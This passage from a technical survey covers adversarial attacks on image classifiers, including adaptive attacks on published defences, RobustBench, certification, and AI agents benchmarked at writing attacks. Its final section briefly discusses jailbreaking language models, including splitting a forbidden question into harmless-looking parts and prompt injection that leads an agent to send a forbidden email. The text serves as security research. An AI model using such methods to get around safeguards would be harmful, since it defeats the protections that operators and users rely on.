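4. They estimated the slope over a wider region from 20,000 random perturbations around the current picture, and took 100 steps using these estimates.

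The last step works because averaging smooths out the jumps in the loss. Suppose the loss moves up and down in tiny steps as a pixel brightens, but rises by 1 overall across the range of changes the attacker is allowed. The gradient at a single point is close to zero or points the wrong way. But the average loss over many brighter versions of the image is still higher than the average over many darker ones, so the attacker knows to brighten the pixel.

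The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack had left a network of this design at 18.5%. Adversarial training alone leaves accuracy well above 0.16%, so the defence had made the adversarially trained network less robust.

#### Imitating the logits of a clean picture

Roth and colleagues had proposed a detector based on noise. It compares the logits of a picture with its logits after adding random noise, and measures how much of its lead the predicted class $y$ loses over another class $i$:

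$$\text{lead lost} = \big(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the loss is above a threshold, the detector rejects the picture. The designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

The table uses invented figures to show why ordinary attacks get caught.

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
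| Clean | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD example | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Carlini–Wagner example | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss, so the wrong class ends up with an abnormally large lead over the others, and adding noise removes some of that lead. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the original label. The defence's designers had also tried PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT). Its examples withstand noise better, but the wrong class's lead is still abnormally large.

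An attacker therefore needs an example whose lead looks normal with and without noise. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean picture $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the altered picture's logits match it, by minimising

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The examples always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack used expectation over transformation (EOT) to average this objective over random noise, the detector caught none. EOT had failed for the designers because they applied it to the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues expect that matching logits would probably not work if the underlying classifier were adversarially trained, because its logits are much harder to imitate.

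### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A case from 2024 shows how far an adaptive attack can lower the score that AutoAttack gives, and also how an adaptive attack can itself go wrong. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence with three parts:

- The classifier receives several versions of the picture at once. For CIFAR pictures, these have resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, all enlarged back to 32. The defence adds random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The inspiration was the constant small movements of the human eye.
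- Several layers of the network each make their own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the final layer see a car, the intermediate layers mostly still see a dog.
- A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that one badly fooled layer cannot decide the result.

Suppose two layers give "dog" and "car" the logits (4, 1) and (3, 1), while a fooled layer gives (0, 20). The averages are 2.3 for dog and 7.3 for car, so averaging gives the label car. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which is zero for both classes. Finally, it takes the median for each class. Dog gets 0 and car gets −2, so the label is dog. The released code uses the third-highest value instead of the median.

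Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 percentage points above the best earlier defence. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could interpret. For example, an attack targeting "cat" from a blank picture produces cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, so the gradients seemed informative.

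#### A test that the original attack failed

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code. The largest models were not public, and AutoAttack left this version with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then checked whether the attack was strong enough to be believed, using a unit test that Zimmermann and colleagues had devised:

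1. Keep the trained defence but replace its final layer.
2. Train the new final layer so that every test picture has another picture within the budget that gets a different label. The tester now knows that an adversarial example exists for each one.
3. Run the original attack on this modified model.
4. If the attack misses any of the planted examples, it is too weak to show that the real defence is robust.

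The original attack passed the test on only 60% of the pictures, so many of its failures against the real model could have happened because the search missed an adversarial example. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the defence was robust, because the test measures only the attack.

Plots of the loss along a slice through the space of pictures suggested a cause. The loss was full of sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when the random choices were fixed, though a misleading dip remained.

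#### From 61.8% to about 11%

The new attack made four changes:

1. It used ordinary PGD with 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues think that the large number of steps helped it cope with the randomness.
2. It replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier version and then tested the examples on the real defence. In CrossMax, the layer that determines a class's score keeps changing as the attack proceeds, which makes the gradients a poor guide.
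3. It added EOT.
4. It averaged gradients over as many as 100 random choices per step, added further PGD steps, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the logit margin.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
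| Plus tuning and the new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The tests used only 100 pictures, so the final figures could easily be off by 6 points, but sampling error cannot explain a 50-point drop. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had evaluated the defence independently before the two teams combined their results, also reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 with an attack based on APGD. Croce and Hein had designed AutoAttack too, so they needed to adapt their own tool to this defence.

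The defence still provides some robustness, since an undefended network's accuracy under attack would be close to 0%. But its interpretable gradients were misleading evidence for the 62% figure.

#### The bug in the first attack

In November 2024, an earlier version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round was supposed to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original picture, but the code measured the distance from the previous round's output instead. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports changes of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds, the changes could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise.

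Fort reported the error in December 2024, and the attackers acknowledged it within days. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, which saves the altered pictures to disk and uses a separate script to test them against the original pictures and the original defence. When the same code builds the examples and checks their distance from the originals, this kind of mistake can go unnoticed.

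The dispute did not end completely. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence, using attacks that stayed within the limit. That result is compatible with the 13.8%, because the models and attacks differ, and it suggests that the larger version also falls well short of the original 48%.

Fort also questioned whether all successful attacks should count as errors. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the model that an altered picture of a house showed a road, and that an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. If a change within 8/255 can alter what people see, the original label may no longer be right. But the demonstration used only two pictures and gave the audience only a few classes to choose from. Zhang and colleagues looked at their own examples and found that some changes resembled the new class and others didn't.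 A study that used many pictures and let people answer in their own words could estimate how much of the 89% error rate comes from pictures whose original label is no longer right.

### The dispute over diffusion-based purification

Purification defences, such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, try to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches an ordinary classifier. More recent versions use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The best-known one, DiffPure, adds random noise to the picture and then has a diffusion model remove the noise. There must be enough noise to drown out the perturbation, but not so much that it erases the object. DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same figure.

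Attacking such a defence requires a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which can take more memory than a computer has. Testers have used several shortcuts. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared them on DiffPure with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | How it gets the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier as if it did nothing | 81.5% |
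| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method, which depends on a numerical solver | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Backpropagation through a purifier with fewer steps | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | Backpropagation through a purifier with fewer steps | 46.8% |

Using the better gradient in the same type of attack lowered accuracy by 28 points. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT, so Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for testing these defences. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and attacked it with full gradients and many random samples.

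BPDA did badly against diffusion purifiers, although it had broken several earlier defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA's approximation suits filters such as blurring or JPEG compression because they barely change a clean picture, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes.

#### One try or many

Purification is random, but most tests purified the final picture only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that this underestimates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the picture. If a picture fools the system 20% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If the system instead purifies the picture eleven times and takes a majority vote, the chance of an error is only about 1%, assuming the tries are independent.

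In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) tested both cases. They also found errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks, such as denoising steps that ran at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes. When they corrected these errors and counted success over repeated tries, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Majority voting restored part of the robustness against attacks with a fixed budget.

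They then used smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels together, which reduced accuracy to about 0% even with voting. This attack does not keep to the usual pixel limit, so under the 2019 guidelines it shows that the defences may be of limited use in practice, but it does not refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 8/255.

Attackers also disagree about the best method. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, added extra losses at intermediate denoising steps to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding on the way back to the picture. Wang and colleagues argued that averaging gradients over all random purifications pulls the attack in conflicting directions, so they concentrated on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues found that such additions weakened attacks, and that a standard attack with correct gradients did better. They used up to 128 random samples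 per step on CIFAR-10.

#### Does purification remove the perturbation?

These defences are based on the idea that a diffusion model removes an attack by returning the picture to the range of natural images. Kassis and colleagues argue that the diffusion model is itself a neural network that an attacker can steer. According to their theorem, an attack with accurate gradients changes what the purifier generates, rather than only searching for pictures that slip past it. The theorem does not establish how much the attacker must change the picture, so the evidence that the defence fails within a given limit comes from the experiments.

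Other work also suggests that purifiers do little cleaning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, concluded that the defence works mainly because its randomness makes effective attack directions hard to find, and that it can be weak at removing perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

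Defenders have responded with new designs. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeatedly adjust the incoming picture, using a diffusion model at several noise levels at once. High noise gives a rough picture with less of the perturbation in it, and low noise brings back the details. They report better robustness than earlier purifiers against several adaptive attacks, including the one from DiffBreak. They also warn that an attack which does not differentiate correctly through the adjustment loop can make the defence look much more robust than it is. Better gradients have often lowered the scores of earlier purifiers, so outside tests of the new designs matter more than the designers' own.

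### Canaries planted during training

Zimmermann's unit test plants examples after training, to check an attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* plants them before training, to look for weak points in the defence. A canary is a training picture with a deliberately wrong label. The method works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on the original data and use it to find pictures that are probably close to a decision boundary.
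2. Replace each chosen picture's label with the wrong class that the reference model ranks highest.
3. Train the defence on the data with these wrong labels included.
4. For every canary whose wrong label the model has learned, search for a perturbation within the budget that brings back the true label.

To choose the pictures, the method estimates how far an attack could reduce the lead $m(x)$ of the correct class over its strongest rival:

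$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

The last term adds up the absolute values of the gradient. Suppose one picture has a lead of 2 and a gradient sum of 50, and a second has a lead of 3 and a sum of 120. At a budget of 8/255, their scores are 0.43 and −0.76. The method selects the second picture, despite its larger lead, because that lead should disappear faster under attack.

In one test on CIFAR-10, canaries made up 1% of the training pictures for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. With perturbations limited to 8/255, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the pictures that the model classified correctly. The search restored the true label for 91.10% of the learned canaries. The paper reports a similar gap for two other forms of adversarial training.

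These two rates measure different things. The canaries have wrong labels and were probably already near a boundary, and the search pushes them back towards their true class. That should be easier than giving an ordinary picture a wrong label. The 91% therefore measures how the defence behaves on difficult training examples, which an average over ordinary test pictures can hide. It doesn't mean that the model's true robust accuracy is 9%. The search used 20 steps of PGD without random starts, so a gradient-masking defence could pass this audit too.

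### Can a program write adaptive attacks?

Few people test any one new defence, partly because researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence publishable. Automation would help, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they tested. AI agents that read and write code could in principle automate the work differently, by devising a new attack for each defence.

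Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark to measure this. They started with 612,495 papers and used a simple classifier and then GPT-4o to narrow them to 1,652 possible defences. They then selected 211 by hand that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could not get most of the code to run after several hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code written for teaching.

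The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of the pictures. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean pictures. The team's own agent works in four stages, and the figures show how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each stage:

| Stage | Defences completed |
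|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

Many attempts failed before the attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. In other cases the agent produced a useless gradient. Once, it wrapped a non-differentiable defence in code that returned the sum of the pixels as the gradient. Giving the agent the paper that described the defence did not help, and could make the results worse.

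The version published at ICML 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, reports higher scores with newer models:

| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equal on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. A benchmark made only of exercises would have missed most of that progress. The scores date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Claudini* reports that agents have also designed new attacks on language models that outperform earlier methods.

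A perfect attacker might not reach 100% on this benchmark, because the collection may include a few forms of adversarial training. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues keeps about half its clean accuracy even under AutoAttack, so a strong attack on such a network could still count as a failure. The rule can also miss serious flaws. If a defence had a clean accuracy of 90% and a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack, an attack that cut its accuracy to 50% would refute the claim but would not count as a success.

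## How much robustness survives strong tests

Stronger attacks have broken most published defences, but adversarial training has largely held up. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 still classifies 44.04% of test pictures correctly at 8/255, after years of attempts to break it. The best newer networks reach about 74%.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss on the training pictures low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low after an attack has done as much damage as the budget allows:

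$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. Training alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and run PGD on them, usually for ten steps, without changing the weights.
2. Keep the correct labels and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
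3. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the score counted as positive when the label is right. The best attack lowers it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so adversarial training minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|)}\Big)$$

In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the attack reduced the margin from 0.5 to −0.46. The ordinary loss for that picture is 0.47 and the adversarial loss is 0.95. Training can lower the adversarial loss only by raising the margin faster than the total size of the weights. Patterns that spread tiny weights over thousands of pixels usually add too little margin for their total weight, so the classifier stops relying on them, even though they help on unaltered pictures.

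In a deep network, PGD only approximates the maximum loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. But the trained network has no rounding step, random choice or inner loop to spoil an attacker's gradients. Different attacks also produce nearly the same results. In *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best attack on the network by Mądry and colleagues beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack with a different design, matches AutoAttack on leading networks. All these attacks could miss the same adversarial examples, but each new design has made that less likely.

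Adversarial training has a weakness called robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack on test pictures peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. More training data reduces this overfitting and has driven much of the later progress.

### How RobustBench keeps score

RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues set up, runs AutoAttack on each submitted network with fixed limits on perturbation size. The L∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Entrants must publish a paper and provide the trained weights.

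The ranking excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Testing each of these requires its own adaptive attack, and no standard test works reliably across them. The rule excludes many of the defences that earlier attacks broke, including diffusion-based purification. It would also exclude a good defence of the same kind. Croce and colleagues accept this bias in return for more reliable figures.

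Anyone can submit a stronger attack. The table then shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, and ranks networks by the lower figure. AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. This warning flagged the network by Xiao and colleagues, whose recorded accuracy has dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%.

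The current CIFAR-10 leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A method called MeanSparse at first seemed to improve on it. MeanSparse adds an operator to a finished network to suppress small variations in its features, and AutoAttack gave the combination 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get a gradient past the operator then lowered this to 73.10%. The same thing happened with two other networks, according to the RobustBench tables:

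| Original network | Original accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader, 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 network from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the addition raised the AutoAttack score but made the network slightly less robust to the stronger attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses only the AutoAttack scores and so still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

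### From 44% to 74%

The next table tracks the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, starting with the two networks used as reference points in 2020. Carmon and colleagues trained the second with extra images that nobody had labelled by hand.

| Published | Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
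| 2019, Carmon and colleagues | Unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Unlabelled | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Unlabelled | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points in the first three years and by about 8 in the next four. Bunzel notes that, as of July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024.

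*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure that is not in the ranking. Its model scores 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures. The AutoAttack score is 1.3 points above that of Bartoldson and colleagues, but it comes from the designers' own test.

In the same experiments, a smaller transformer trained only on CIFAR-10's own images kept 56.9% accuracy against 40-step PGD. Training with nine generated images for every real one raised this to 73.8%, and raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%.

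Training these networks takes a lot of computing for such small pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Their leading network, which sorts thumbnails into ten classes, needed over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. That is a few per cent of the roughly $4\times10^{22}$ that their rule of thumb gives for the language model Llama 7B. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI chips, at 3.18 updates per second. If each of their 10,000 epochs had 50,000 pictures, the usual count for CIFAR-10, the run took about 43 hours.

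On ImageNet, where the budget is half as large, the top network in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. It is a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse added, so the AutoAttack figure may be too high for the reason above. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), a Swin-L without MeanSparse scored 79.7% and 62.3%. Those figures come from only 1,000 pictures and could be off by 3 points, so they don't show which version is better. The Swin-L without MeanSparse was trained for 300 passes through ImageNet, with a three-step attack at every update.

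Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier misclassifies 0.5%. Much of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across all the datasets used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

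### Does more computing solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robustness would keep improving with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, using seven sets of pictures of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which for perfect synthetic pictures reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

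Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training pictures.

According to the formula, the previous best network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights, down from 267 million, and it scored 71.59%, up from 70.69%.

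The long-range prediction is much less certain. The curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, and matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This prediction extrapolates the trend to a billion times the computing used in the researchers' largest run. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, although the researchers argue for better ones.

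#### People on the same pictures

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the altered pictures and then the originals, rating their confidence each time. GPT-4 also labelled the altered pictures. On average, the people scored 25 points lower on the altered pictures than on the originals.

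The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, which is 28% of the network's errors. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues take the closeness of this figure to the predicted ceiling as support for their formula. I would put less weight on the match than they do, because the ceiling comes from a very long extrapolation and the human figure relies on the answers of three co-authors.

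The 727 pictures show that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. That share probably depends on which network is attacked, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce features that people also recognise.

#### Robustness without adversarial training

Because adversarial training is demanding, some researchers have looked for other ways to make networks robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators and pull their neighbours back into step after a disturbance. The network reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, without training on adversarial examples.

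The oscillators start from random positions, so the figure comes from the randomised version of AutoAttack and does not belong in the table above. The paper compares it with 71.29% for DiffPure under the same kind of test. But DiffPure's score fell sharply when Lee and Kim attacked it with better gradients, so the new defence also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack by independent researchers before its figure can be strong evidence of robustness.

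### What a certificate adds

All the figures so far are upper bounds on robustness. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, gives a lower bound for L2 changes and works with large networks. It classifies many copies of a picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and outputs the most common label.

Suppose the network answers "panda" on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of copies, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Even for the least favourable network, the share of "panda" answers cannot fall below

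$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label is safe while this stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, $R$ is 0.64, and a change of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the copies labelled "panda". In practice the tester estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, so the certificate holds with high probability. If all 1,000 sampled copies are labelled "panda", $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives an $R$ of 1.23.

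That is well short of the 1.74 that a smoothing certificate would need to cover every L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR picture.

The lower bound from a certificate and the upper bound from an attack can be very close. RobustBench has one CIFAR-10 entry with a proof, a five-layer network trained with another certification method. The proof covers 32.24% of the test pictures at 8/255, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correct, so robustness is unsettled for only about 40 of the 10,000 pictures. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For the top-ranked entry, RobustBench gives an upper bound of 73.71% and no certified lower bound.

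Certified networks are also often tested against smaller perturbations. *LipShiFT* (2025), which presents a certified vision transformer, runs AutoAttack with L2 changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, while RobustBench allows up to 0.5.

### Outside the threat model

A robustness score applies to one distance measure and one budget. A network that resists every L∞ change of up to 8/255 also resists every L2 change of length up to 0.031, but that is only a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget. Its resistance to larger L2 changes depends on how well its training generalises.

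Robustness generalises to some extent. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on images corrupted by blur, noise and other effects. Network design also affects this generalisation. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used a few small convolutions in place of the layer that cuts an image into patches, and their L∞-trained ImageNet networks became more robust to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training.

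Talluri summarises a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging combination of attack and strength, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models whose average had improved. The test is severe, since a model fails overall if it fails on one of the 180 combinations, but a real attacker has the same freedom to choose.

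#### Stickers and patches

L∞ training includes nothing like a patch. A patch covering 5% of a CIFAR image can change 153 values by up to 1 each, for a total L2 length of about 12. That is seven times the largest L2 length possible when each value can change by at most 8/255.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) tested PGD training and randomised smoothing against the eyeglass frames, the stop-sign stickers and the adversarial patch. Neither defence gave much protection. They then trained networks against an attack that places a small, optimised rectangle in the picture, and these networks resisted the physical attacks far better. Adversarial training can therefore help against stickers if the attack used in training resembles them.

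RobustBench has no figures showing whether its newer top-ranked models do better against physical attacks. Croce and colleagues named patches as a candidate for a future ranking and warned that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. The faint noise on printed ballots is closer to what L∞ training covers than patches are, so the answer may differ between physical attacks.

#### Pictures that divide robust networks

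Reznik and colleagues studied how robust networks classify pictures far from any in their training data. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each assigned to different classes by two robust ImageNet networks. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Exactly one of the two networks used for each picture agrees with a given person, so the average has to be 50%, and these figures show only that no network did clearly better than the others. The 17 robust networks that played no part in making the pictures are better evidence. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people noticeably more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest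 link.

### Are language models harder to test?

Research on image classifiers at least has a precisely defined problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models has lost this precision and is making no real progress. They give three reasons, each of which is the lack of something that adversarial training or RobustBench depends on.

- **Definition.** A tester can check whether a label is wrong and whether a change is within 8/255. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and an attacker may type anything, or even retrain the model.
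- **Search.** Text comes in discrete pieces, which makes gradients a poor guide, and human experts still find stronger attacks than programs do. Defenders therefore lack a reliable way to solve the inner maximisation.
- **Measurement.** Researchers often let another language model judge the answers. The judge can be wrong, and a defence that filters output in a similar way will score well by sharing its mistakes. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test.

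Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has moved from a toy problem to real security, which was bound to be harder to measure. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of tiny perturbations supports this. Another is that preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying every picture correctly, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts.

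Newer models are also harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case. Fewer successful attacks may still be very useful to companies that use several layers of protection, even if outsiders find the whole system harder to test.

The argument is weaker for some problems, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A tester can often check directly whether the agent followed those instructions, for example by sending a forbidden email. The agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* suggest that automated search may also be improving.

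Rando and colleagues recommend that work aimed at scientific understanding return to narrow problems with a clear measure of success. Attacking language models through images is one such problem. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary PGD to make slightly altered images that fooled current commercial models, so the older problem of adversarial images remains unsolved in newer systems too.
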